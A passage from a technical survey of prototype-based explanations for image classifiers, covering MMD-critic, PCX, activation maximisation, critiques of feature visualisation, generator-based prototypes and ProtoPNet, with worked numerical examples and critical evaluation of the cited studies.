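A large positive $f(x)$ means that the prototypes under-represent images like $x$, and a large negative $f(x)$ means that they over-represent them. The criticisms are the images where $f$ is furthest from zero, with an extra term that favours criticisms that differ from one another. If the class had a sixth image at 20, the prototypes would still be 2 and 9. At 20, $f$ would be about 0.17, while at the other unchosen images it would be within 0.04 of zero, so the image at 20 would be the first criticism.

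MMD-critic gives all prototypes equal weight, even though prototype 2 stands for three images and prototype 9 for two. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends the method by giving each prototype a non-negative weight that indicates its importance.

The evidence that criticisms help people is thin. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, four men saw six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new image to one of the groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all the images. They also took longer with criticisms, averaging 1.37 minutes per question compared with 1.04 for prototypes alone. With four participants and standard deviations between 20 and 41 percentage points, the difference between 75% and 87.5% could easily be due to chance.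 The participants sorted animals rather than predicting what a network would do, so even a much larger version of the study would not show that the images explain a network.

### Pixels, features and contributions

Both algorithms need only distances or similarities between images. What the chosen images explain depends on how somebody measures these.

Bien and Tibshirani compared the pixels of their digits, correcting for the thickness and slant of the strokes. Because no network is involved, these prototypes describe only the data. Kim and colleagues also used pixels for digits, but for photographs of dogs they used vectors of 2,048 features from a ResNet. Those prototypes describe how the network represents the dogs. Their criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and dogs in costumes, which lie in unusual places in the feature space.

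*ProtoSelect on Adult Census and CIFAR10*, a tutorial from the software company Seldon, applies ProtoSelect to the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10. It selects 31 prototypes from 1,000 photographs. The nearest prototype in feature space had the correct label for 87.0% of new photographs, compared with 77.3% when random sets of photographs of the same size were used instead. Because random photographs do so well, most of this accuracy must come from the features, not the selection. Two prototypes were enough for airplanes, but cars needed at least six. This suggests that the network's features vary more among these cars than among the airplanes, though the cars themselves may not be more varied.

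An untrained network would also yield prototypes, because its random filters still turn every photograph into a vector, and the distances between vectors can still be measured. The chosen images would probably look convincing too, since a prototype for "car" would usually be a photograph that somebody had labelled as a car. Plausible prototypes are therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything. A better test is to run the same selection on a trained and an untrained network, then compare the prototypes or the accuracy of the nearest-prototype rule.

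Like centroids, prototypes chosen by features do not depend on the class weights. Replacing all the weights of the final layer with random numbers would make the predictions useless but leave the prototypes unchanged.

To explain decisions, prototypes have to be selected by taking into account how much each feature contributed to the prediction. In a network with a single linear layer at the end, a feature's contribution to a logit is its pooled value times its class weight. Suppose two photographs of flamingos have the values (4,3,0) and (4,3,5) for feathers, redness and grass, and the weights for "flamingo" are (1,2,0). The photographs are 5 units apart in feature values, but their contributions are identical, (4,6,0), because grass has a weight of zero. Prototypes based on contributions would also correctly describe the decisions of an untrained network, even though those decisions are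 no better than guessing.

### Prototypes of decisions

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use contributions in a post-hoc method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, or PCX. They treat each channel of a layer, meaning the output of one filter at all locations, as a concept. (They note that directions in feature space could serve instead.) Their default way to calculate contributions is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of a class and works backwards. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes on to each input $i$ the share

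$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what the input contributed to the unit's value and $z_j$ is the total. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 2, they receive 2 and 4. After repeating this down to the chosen layer and adding up each channel's relevance over all locations, PCX has one relevance score per concept for every training image.

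It then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the relevance vectors of each class. Such a model describes a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

$$p_k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i),$$

where $\nu$ is a relevance vector, and cluster $i$ of class $k$ has the share $\lambda_i$ of the images, the centre $\mu_i$ and the covariance $\Sigma_i$, which describes its spread. Dreyer and colleagues regard each centre as the prototype of a "prediction strategy", such as recognising flamingos that stand in water. To show a centre to a person, they display the training image closest to it.

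For a new photograph, PCX computes the relevance vector $\nu$ and its log-likelihood, $\log p_k(\nu)$, for the predicted class. A low value suggests that the network reached its prediction in an unusual way, though the prediction may still be correct. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ from the nearest prototype shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In an example from the appendix to *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, a VGG-16 correctly recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but the likelihood was low because the fence contributed to the prediction but not to the nearest prototype.

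#### Tests of PCX

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance vectors with plain activations, which record how strongly each channel responded, whether or not it mattered for the prediction. They used three ImageNet networks and averaged the results over many layers. Each cell gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and higher values are better.

| Vectors used | Assigning images to the right cluster (%) | Detecting outliers (AUC, %) | Faithfulness |
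|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 |
| Activations, maximum | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
| Activations, mean | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |

The first test fitted eight clusters to eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and checked whether new images ended up in the right cluster. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The second test added outliers, which were images of other classes from the same animal family. The AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random normal image, so guessing would score 50%. Relevance scores did much better on both tests, but part of this advantage may be built in, because the relevance calculation starts from the logit of one class and its results therefore already carry information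 about that class's weights.

The faithfulness test gives more direct evidence of what the network uses. The researchers switched off concepts one after another, starting with those most relevant to the nearest prototype, and measured how far the logit fell. Relevance scores beat maximum activations by only 3% to 17%, which is larger than the standard errors but modest for a method meant to describe decisions. Using more prototypes per class did not significantly improve the score, except when the researchers switched off only the top 10% of concepts.

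PCX was good at recognising images that did not belong to the task. For networks trained on CUB-200, Dreyer and colleagues mixed in indoor scenes, places, textures and ImageNet photographs without birds. PCX had an average AUC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the network's own softmax confidence and 87.4% for Energy, an established score computed from the logits. Measuring only the distance to the nearest prototype gave 97.1%, so the covariances added little. They are also hard to estimate for this dataset, because a full covariance matrix for 512 concepts has 131,328 separate entries and each species has about 30 training photographs. PCX's lead depends on the dataset. Energy did slightly better on ImageNet (99.6% against 99.1%) and on CIFAR-10 (89.5% against 87.2%).

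#### When the usual way of deciding is wrong

A likelihood measures how usual a decision is for a network, so a decision can score as ordinary even when it relies on a flawed feature that the network often uses. One of the ImageNet networks labelled a blurry indoor photograph as a "Windsor tie", and its PCX likelihood was ordinary because blur was also highly relevant for one of the prototypes of that class. Many of the training photographs of ties have a low resolution. Comparing the photograph with the prototype revealed the reliance on blur, which the likelihood did not.

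Prototypes revealed other problems of this kind. For the class "carton", the prototype's most relevant concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers many of the training photographs. The class "tiger cat" contains actual tigers, probably because the people who built ImageNet collected images by keyword. When a ResNet-18 correctly labelled an orange cat asleep on a blanket, the most similar prototype was a tiger.

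The number of prototypes used for a class affects which images count as outliers, even though the network stays the same. Some photographs in the "carton" class show cats sitting in boxes, and the network uses the cats as evidence for "carton". These photographs were outliers when the class had a single prototype, but with eight they had a prototype of their own, and a new photograph of a cat in a box would count as typical. Using more prototypes also makes them less stable when the training data changes. Dreyer and colleagues leave the question of how to choose the number automatically to future work.

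*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends PCX from classification to networks that outline regions or locate objects in images. As in the original method, it clusters relevance vectors with a mixture model, compares each new prediction with the nearest prototype and labels the prediction as ordinary or an outlier.

### Dependence on the image pool

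Every method in this section chooses from a pool of existing images, usually the training set. The pool affects the choice even when the network stays the same. For example, adding images at 9.5 and 11 to the five images at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 moves the medoid from 3 to 9. Comparing the prototypes of two networks therefore requires using the same pool for both.

Bien and Tibshirani allow prototypes from any finite set, not just the training images. The set can include unlabelled images, which makes it possible to search a much larger collection. In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) use MMD-critic to find training images that illustrate the concepts of a convolutional network. They also warn that when a method tests a network with a separate set of labelled concept images, the choice of that set strongly affects the quality of the explanations.

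Even a larger pool cannot reveal a feature that none of its images contain. Dreyer and colleagues discovered the watermark because the training photographs of cartons had it. If the pool had contained only product photographs without the watermark, the prototypes would have been ordinary cardboard boxes, but the network would still have responded to the watermark. PCX might reveal such a dependence later, when a watermarked photograph arrives and its relevance scores do not fit any prototype, but not in advance.

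Real photographs also show many things at once. If every flamingo in the image pool stands in water, a chosen photograph cannot show whether the network relies on the bird, the water or both. Relevance scores can help separate them if the network processes water and feathers in different channels. Testing how the network responds to a flamingo without water, or to a colour stronger than any in the pool, requires editing or generating an image.

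## Images generated to excite a class output

Activation maximisation starts with an image of random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the output of a chosen part of a network. It needs no pool of photographs. When the output is the logit of a class, researchers often present the finished image as a prototype of that class. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the word this way, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses the method to study what a typical example of a class looks like.

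If $z_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for the image $x$, the method searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x z_c(x)$$

by repeating the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The derivative contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the logit would rise if that value increased slightly. The step size $\eta$ controls how much each update changes the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this is the reverse of training, which changes the weights and leaves the images alone. The search usually ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve even though better images exist. Different random starts can therefore produce different images for the same class.

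Researchers usually maximise the logit rather than the softmax probability. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) explains that the probability of a class can also rise because the other classes become less likely. If two classes have logits of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises this to 99% without adding any evidence for the first class.

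### Why the unconstrained result looks like noise

Without further restrictions, the finished image tends to look like coloured static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but the update rule adjusts each value separately and does not require this. The effects of many tiny adjustments add up. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the derivative is either 0.01 or −0.01 for each of an image's 150,528 values. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit would be hardly noticeable to a person, but it would raise the logit by about 15, provided that the derivatives stay the same along the way.

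*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the resulting fine patterns to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The search has still worked when it produces static, because the network gives these images a high logit, but they are weak evidence of how it handles photographs.

Researchers therefore add regularisers, which steer the search towards images that look more like photographs. For example, suppose a logit equals $3a - 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the brightnesses of two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1. The logit reaches its maximum of 3 when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the sharpest possible contrast. Subtracting a smoothness penalty of $5(a-b)^2$ moves the best values to 1 and 0.8, where the logit is only 1.4. With a penalty half as strong, the best values are 1 and 0.6. The network is the same in all three cases, so part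 of what the image shows depends on the choice of penalty.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists several regularisers from earlier work, and later methods combine or extend them:

- A penalty on large pixel values keeps most of the image grey, with a few edges and patches of colour where they raise the output most.
- A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the example with $a$ and $b$. Blurring the image between updates has a similar effect.
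- Random shifts, rotations or changes of size between updates favour patterns that still work after a small movement. Static that depends on the exact position of each pixel does not.
- A patch prior pulls small pieces of the image towards pieces of real photographs.
- An image generator restricts the search to pictures that the generator can produce.

The items further down the list use more knowledge about real images, which makes the result easier to recognise but makes it harder to tell what the classifier contributed.

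### The most exciting image and the most typical one

Even a perfectly natural-looking result would not have to be typical, because a logit favours extreme members of a class over central ones.

In the example of the red-winged blackbirds, each bird has only one of the two features, depending on its sex. With the class weights (1,1), each bird scores 8 or 10. An image with the features (10,10) would score 20, so the search would favour a bird with both the male's red shoulder patch and the female's brown streaks. The class centroid scores 9, which is between the scores of the real birds.

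*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) compared an optimised image with a portrait photograph in a model that predicts brain responses to pictures. The image, optimised for a brain area that responds to faces, produced about four times the predicted response of the photograph. The comparison used only one portrait. The model is not a classifier, but optimising an image for it works in the same way. According to the paper, a strong response does not mean the model treats the optimised image as a face in any everyday sense.

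An image that strongly excites a class output can still look typical of the class. For instance, an image that exaggerates a banana's features may look very typical to people who prefer a clean yellow one. This varies by class, so a high logit is not enough to show that a generated image is typical.

Recent work generates typical images more directly. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) averages a text-to-image generator's internal representations of a concept and turns the average back into a picture. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) generates pictures from the name and description of each class, averages their feature vectors into a class centroid, and assigns a new photograph to the class whose centroid gives the largest dot product. No classifier's logit influences the pictures in either case, so they show what a generator produces for the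 word "flamingo", which may differ from what a particular classifier uses to recognise one.

### Do generated images and photographs take the same path?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes generated images in the same way as photographs. They argue that if a generated image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, not just produce the same final answer.

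They generated ten images to excite the class output for each of ten randomly chosen classes in Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, using a standard method that Chris Olah and others published in 2017. They then compared the activations in every layer by rank correlation, which is 1 when two images put the units in the same order from weakest to strongest. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity of two photographs of different classes.

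In the first two thirds of the layers, the generated images scored close to 0, and a generated cat resembled real cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, because a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in texture. But the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble a real one.

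Geirhos and colleagues used two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes, to check whether any unusual image would fail this test. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than the generated images resembled ImageNet photographs. An unusual subject is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the generated images may be more unusual than these photographs.

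An image could pass the test and still be a misleading explanation. Suppose that all the cows in the training data stand on grass and that a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic generated picture of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate the same units as the photographs, but a viewer could wrongly conclude from it that the unit detects cows.

#### Networks altered to mislead

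Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its generated images while barely changing its ordinary behaviour. They added components that affect the output for generated images but hardly ever for photographs. In Inception-V1, they made activation maximisation produce pictures of their choice, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 channels of one layer yield nearly the same image with no loss of accuracy.

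This matters most to an outside inspector who receives a network from someone with a reason to hide its flaws. For networks that nobody has tampered with, it proves only that generated images can fail to reflect a network's ordinary behaviour. The comparison of activations is better evidence that this happens in practice, at least in the one network that Geirhos and colleagues tested.

#### What a maximum can reveal in principle

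Their third argument, a mathematical one, is that two functions can have the same maximising and minimising images but give different outputs for other images. Suppose an output depends only on how pink an image is, and is 0 for no pink and 1 for completely pink. The output might stay at 0 until the image is half pink and then climb to 1, or it might climb to 1 by the halfway point and stay there. A completely pink image maximises both functions, and an image without pink minimises both, but for a half-pink photograph one output is 0 and the other is 1.

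Someone who knows only the two extreme images and their outputs can always guess the midpoint, 0.5, and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. Knowing that the output only rises as the pixel values rise doesn't help. A smaller error can be guaranteed only under very strong assumptions, such as that the output is a linear function of a single number.

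The proof covers the worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not show how often trained networks behave like the two functions in the example. The proof also applies to the real photographs that excite a unit most, so it gives no reason to prefer them to generated images.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply that a test set has the same weakness, because two networks can agree on every test image and still differ on other images. They see generated images as a supplement to such tests, and tried to make images that pass the comparison of activations.

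Tagade and Rumbelow define a prototype as an input that maximises the logit of a class while keeping the network's internal activations close to those that natural images produce. They set two criteria for this closeness. The distance between the prototype's activations and the average activations of the class, summed over all layers, should be no larger than the distance for any individual photograph. The prototype's rank correlation with that average should also be at least as high as that of any photograph in every layer.

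The procedure starts with random pixels and first adjusts them until the network assigns all classes about the same probability. It then takes 512 steps to minimise the sum of two losses. One is the negative of the class logit, so minimising it raises the logit. The other penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Random rotations, shifts and changes of size discourage patterns that raise the logit only in one exact position.

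Neither loss includes the internal activations on which the definition depends. Tagade and Rumbelow instead used them to choose the transformations. They tried 125 combinations and kept the one whose goldfish prototype produced activations in ResNet-18 with the highest rank correlation to the average activations for 100 goldfish photographs. The selected combination rotates the image by up to 180 degrees, so the prototype has to excite the class output even when it is upside down, as real photographs seldom are.

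They then generated a prototype for each of 11 random ImageNet classes and compared its activations with the average activations for 100 photographs of the class. The table gives the mean rank correlation over all layers.

| Compared with the average activations of the class | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
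| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes came closer to the average than the typical photograph did. The older method did much worse on the three examples that Tagade and Rumbelow show. For "flute", the older method's image had a correlation of 0.31 in ResNet-18, compared with 0.54 for the new prototype; for "Alaskan malamute", the correlations were 0.22 and 0.53. So generated images do not have to take an unnatural path through a network, and at least part of what Geirhos and colleagues found was due to the method they tested.

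The comparison is less independent than it looks, because the same measure, computed with natural images, guided the choice of transformations. The older method was not tuned this way. The problem is smaller because the goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and settings chosen for ResNet-18 also worked for Inception-V1. Still, the tuning makes a high score unsurprising, and it means that the method is not entirely independent of data, although it is described that way.

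The prototypes also fall short of the strict definition, which requires the condition on rank correlation to hold for every layer and every photograph. When the prototypes were compared with photographs on average, the condition held for 38 of the 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 147 of the 224 in Inception-V1.

Scoring higher than real photographs is not necessarily a sign of quality. Each photograph has the flute in a different place, so averaging activations over 100 photographs blurs its position. A generated image with pieces of flute all over the frame might match this blurred average better than any photograph of one flute. The image would then be typical in the sense of being close to the class average, but that would not make it look like a member of the class.

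Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they do not address the altered networks, so their method could still mislead an inspector who has reason to distrust a network's supplier.

### An academic gown and a mortarboard

Generated images might help people predict a network's mistakes. Tagade and Rumbelow tried this with ResNet-18 prototypes for two related classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the flat cap that graduates wear).

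The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, which led to the prediction that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. This was tested on photographs from the internet, about 50 of lighter-skinned wearers and about 50 of darker-skinned wearers. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned wearers and 60% for darker-skinned ones.

They report no significance test. With 50 photographs per group, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, so a gap of 12.5 points could easily be due to chance. The numbers are also uncertain, because no number of correct answers out of 50 gives 72.5%. This experiment is therefore weak evidence for the prediction, although the prediction may well be true, especially since Tagade and Rumbelow found that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in the training photographs.

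The prototype for "mortarboard" showed much less of a face. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would often label a mortarboard as a gown if a face was visible. Accuracy was 92.3% for mortarboards without a face and 70.5% for mortarboards with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. None of the photographs with faces contained a gown. If these groups also had about 50 photographs each, the gap of almost 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

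The face itself may not have caused the errors, because photographs of people wearing mortarboards differ in other ways from photographs of mortarboards alone. The cap may be smaller, or the person's shoulders may be visible. A better test would be to add a face to a photograph and change nothing else.

The case study illustrates an advantage of generated images over chosen photographs, where a face could appear just because people wear gowns. The search started with random pixels, and a penalty on sharp contrasts cannot produce a face, so the face appeared because it raised the logit. But two classes picked by the researchers cannot show how often such predictions come true. That would require recording predictions from the prototypes of many classes and testing them all.

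### Steering an image generator

Images made with a generator can be much more realistic than those made with a smoothness penalty. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, May 2026) uses the text-to-image generator FLUX.1-schnell to explain an existing classifier without access to the classifier's training images. It keeps both networks frozen and changes the numerical representation of the text prompt, which determines what the generator draws.

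ProDG generates images for single channels of the classifier, not for whole classes, after a change of axes in feature space that leaves every logit unchanged. It looks for images in which one channel dominates. If channel $c$ has its highest activation at the location $(h,w)$, the purity of the image is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{Z_{c,h,w}}{\lVert Z_{:,h,w} \rVert},$$

the channel's activation divided by the length of the whole patch vector there. A patch vector of (6,2,3) has a length of 7, so the purity of the first channel is 6/7, or 0.86. A patch vector of (3,0,0) has a purity of 1, even though the first channel is only half as active. ProDG therefore searches for the clearest example of a channel's feature and not the most exciting one.

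Each search starts from a class name. The method generates an image for every class the classifier can predict, then assigns each channel the name of the class whose image has the highest purity for that channel. It then adjusts the prompt to raise the purity further. One penalty keeps the prompt close to the class name, and another keeps different images for the same channel from becoming too similar.

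To explain the label of a new photograph, ProDG finds the channels that contributed most to the logit. For each one, it shows several generated images with a box around the region where the channel responds.

#### What comes from the classifier and what from the generator

The classifier influences these images only through the purity score. If a channel responds to the pattern on a tortoise's shell and its search starts with the word "tortoise", the generator will probably add a head, four legs and some grass. It adds these details because tortoises in its own training images had them, and it would do so even if the channel responded only to the shell. The box helps by marking part of the picture, but the purity score does not test whether everything inside the box matters.

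A realistic face is therefore weaker evidence of what the classifier uses in a ProDG image than in the academic-gown prototype. The generator has learned that people wear gowns, so it would draw a person whether or not the classifier uses one. This is the same problem as with the cow on the grass, but here the generator adds the accompanying object.

The generator can also leave out features that the classifier uses. A picture of a carton from a general-purpose generator is unlikely to include the Chinese watermark that one ImageNet classifier relied on, and no prompt will reveal a feature that the generator cannot draw. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge this bias and recommend a specialised generator for specialised subjects. They also describe ProDG as mathematically guaranteed to be faithful to the classifier's predictions, but the guarantee covers only the change of axes, which leaves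 the logits the same. It does not ensure that the pictures contain what the channels respond to.

Borycki and colleagues provide some evidence that the classifier shapes the images. When they removed the purity term from the search, the images drifted away from the intended concept, judging by a visual comparison of examples. As with chosen images, a stricter test would be to repeat the search with an untrained classifier.

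### Do generated images help people predict a network?

In a user study with ImageNet photographs, people using ProDG chose the correct explanation 73% of the time, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both take their examples from real images.

The task makes the 0.73 hard to interpret. Participants saw a photograph and two sets of generated images, and chose the set that matched the photograph better. One set was generated from the class names that most strongly activated the relevant channels, and the other from random class names. If the photograph shows a tortoise and only one set contains tortoises, a person can answer correctly without learning anything about the classifier. This description of the task also seems to fit only ProDG, because the other methods do not start from class names. The figures for those methods may therefore come from a different question.

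*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used a task that depends more on the network. Participants saw reference images, either generated or real, that strongly or weakly activated one channel of Inception-V1. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time.

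Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% of the time with real images, and they answered correct trials almost four seconds faster with real images. When they saw only a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% with generated images and 73% with real ones. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't, so unfamiliarity with generated images does not explain the gap. The two experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, but in both, participants were more accurate with real images.

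So generated images carry information about a network, but real photographs carry more for this purpose. Part of the advantage probably comes from the task, because the new photographs were also among the most and least activating ones, which made them similar to the real reference images and easy to tell from each other. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that generated images may also help less because they take a different path through the network from real photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested channels inside the network, so their result does not directly show whether a generated image of a whole class would help.

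Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zimmermann and others that tested whether generated images are better for predicting the effect of a change to an image. It found no evidence that a popular method gave people a better causal understanding of channels than simpler pictures did. Generated images might have had an advantage because the search includes only what raises the output.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), however, describes a feature inside an image generator whose real examples varied so much that no shared concept was visible. Images optimised for the same feature consistently had diagonal compositions. This is one striking case, and the feature does not belong to a classifier, but it suggests that generated images can be useful even if people find photographs more helpful on average. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using generated images to explore a network,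 not to confirm a conclusion about it. If the images suggest that a feature responds to diagonals, a researcher can then test the feature on photographs with and without diagonals.

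## Parts learned as prototypes during training

When prototypes are built into a network, training finds them, and the network classifies images by comparing them with these prototypes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built an early network of this kind, which compares whole images with prototypes. For handwritten digits, an encoder compresses an image's 784 pixel values into 40 numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance between each prototype and the encoded image. A final linear layer turns these 15 distances into ten logits, one for each digit.

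Training minimises four things at once:

- the classification error;
- the difference between each image and its decoded copy;
- the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, which makes the prototypes decode into realistic pictures;
- the distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes out.

Li and colleagues also tried the network on computer-generated pictures of cars. Without the third term, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without the fourth, some prototypes closely resembled one another.

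Because the network classifies an image by its distances from the prototypes, its most important weights are negative. One prototype decodes into an 8 and has a weight of −20.45 for the class "8", so an image far from this prototype gets a much lower score for that class. The correct digit gets the highest score because its score is reduced the least. The decoded pictures can mislead. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −4.82 for "7", −4.14 for "8" and only −2.69 for "2". Li and colleagues suggest that the three digits share it.

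The network labelled 99.22% of new digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity. On the cars, it recognised the viewing angle correctly in 93.5% of images, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary network, a difference of one image out of 154. But these are simple pictures. Chen and colleagues, including Li, report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when it learns from natural photographs. A prototype of a whole bird also can't show that the head matches but the wing does not.

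### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet drops the decoder and compares parts of images. It takes the convolutional layers of an ordinary network and adds two small layers that process each location separately. It then compares the resulting patch vectors with its prototype parts, which are vectors of the same length. For CUB-200, it has ten prototype parts for each species, or 2,000 in total.

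For the part $p_j$, the network computes the squared distance to each of the 49 patch vectors $h_i$, converts the distances into similarities and keeps the largest:

$$s_j = \max_i \log\frac{\|h_i-p_j\|^2+1}{\|h_i-p_j\|^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when a patch vector matches the part exactly. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.21, and squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 4 give similarities of about 2.40, 0.69 and 0.22. Close matches count more, so one part at a squared distance of 0.1 adds more than three parts at a squared distance of 1 add together. A poor match adds almost nothing, but it doesn't subtract anything.

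The 49 similarities form a similarity map, which Chen and colleagues enlarge to the size of the photograph to show where the part matched. The network then takes the maximum of the map as the part's score, so a small sparrow that covers only a few locations can score as highly as a large one. Average pooling would dilute the evidence from those few locations. But with the maximum, a single accidental match in the background can determine the whole score.

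The final linear layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds up the results. Suppose that a network knows only two species, the clay-colored sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, and has two parts for each. The weights between a part and the other species are zero. A new photograph might produce this score sheet:

| Prototype part | Squared distance to the closest patch vector | Similarity | Weight for its own species | Points |
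|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow, head | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.2 | 2.88 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, wing | 1 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 4 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

The clay-colored sparrow has the higher total, with 3.57 points against 0.96. These totals are the logits, and they give the clay-colored sparrow a probability of 93%. Anyone can see on the sheet that most of the difference comes from the head.

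Chen and colleagues illustrate the network with the same two species. In their photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the bird's head has a similarity of 3.954 to the head prototype for its own species and 1.447 to the one for Brewer's sparrow. With the same $\varepsilon$, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

### Training the parts

ProtoPNet's training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its convolutional layers and its parts together, while the final weights stay fixed at 1 between a part and its own species and −0.5 between a part and every other species. The training objective is the usual cross-entropy loss plus weighted versions of two further terms. If $P_y$ is the set of parts that belong to the correct species of an image $x$, and $n$ is the number of training images, these terms are

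$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_{p \in P_y}\min_i \|h_i-p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_{p \notin P_y}\min_i \|h_i-p\|^2 .$$

The cluster term, Clst, is low when every image has at least one patch vector near a part of its own species. The separation term, Sep, is low when every image's patch vectors are far from all parts of other species. The sparrow on the score sheet would add 0.1 to the sum in Clst and −1 to the sum in Sep, so training would tend to reduce the distance to the clay-colored sparrow's head part and increase the distance to Brewer's head part.

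Separation affects what the parts can represent. If both sparrows have a streaked back, a part for the streaks of one species will also match the other, which both the separation term and the negative weight penalise. Chen and colleagues intend the parts to represent features that are characteristic of one species and absent from others. Such a part represents what distinguishes the species, as a class weight vector does.

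The second stage is projection, which replaces each part with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species. Each species has about 30 photographs with 49 locations in each, which gives about 1,470 patch vectors to choose from. After projection, every part is the patch vector of a real photograph, so displaying it no longer requires a decoder.

The third stage adjusts only the final weights. Chen and colleagues use a penalty to push the weights between a part and species other than its own towards zero, so that the network doesn't choose one species mainly because the bird doesn't look like another. With weights of −0.5, Brewer's sparrow on the score sheet would lose about 1.5 points because the bird resembles the clay-colored sparrow. Training can repeat the three stages several times.

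To display a part, Chen and colleagues enlarged its similarity map for the training photograph it came from, then cropped the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of the values. They also searched all the photographs for the patches most similar to each part. These patches generally showed the same feature, such as the yellow wing stripe of a golden-winged warbler, and mostly came from the part's own species. When the closest patches came from several species, the part usually represented background, and the researchers could remove it automatically.

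According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of networks that learn prototypes, researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its final layer is linear, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two properties, but not that the parts are meaningful.

### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

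Projection moves the parts, so it can change the network's predictions. If a part already coincides with a patch vector from a training image, projection has no effect. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for images that the network labelled correctly before projection. It has four main conditions:

- The patch vector closest to each part stays the same after projection.
- Each part moves only a small fraction of its distance from that patch vector.
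- The parts of the correct species are already fairly close to the image.
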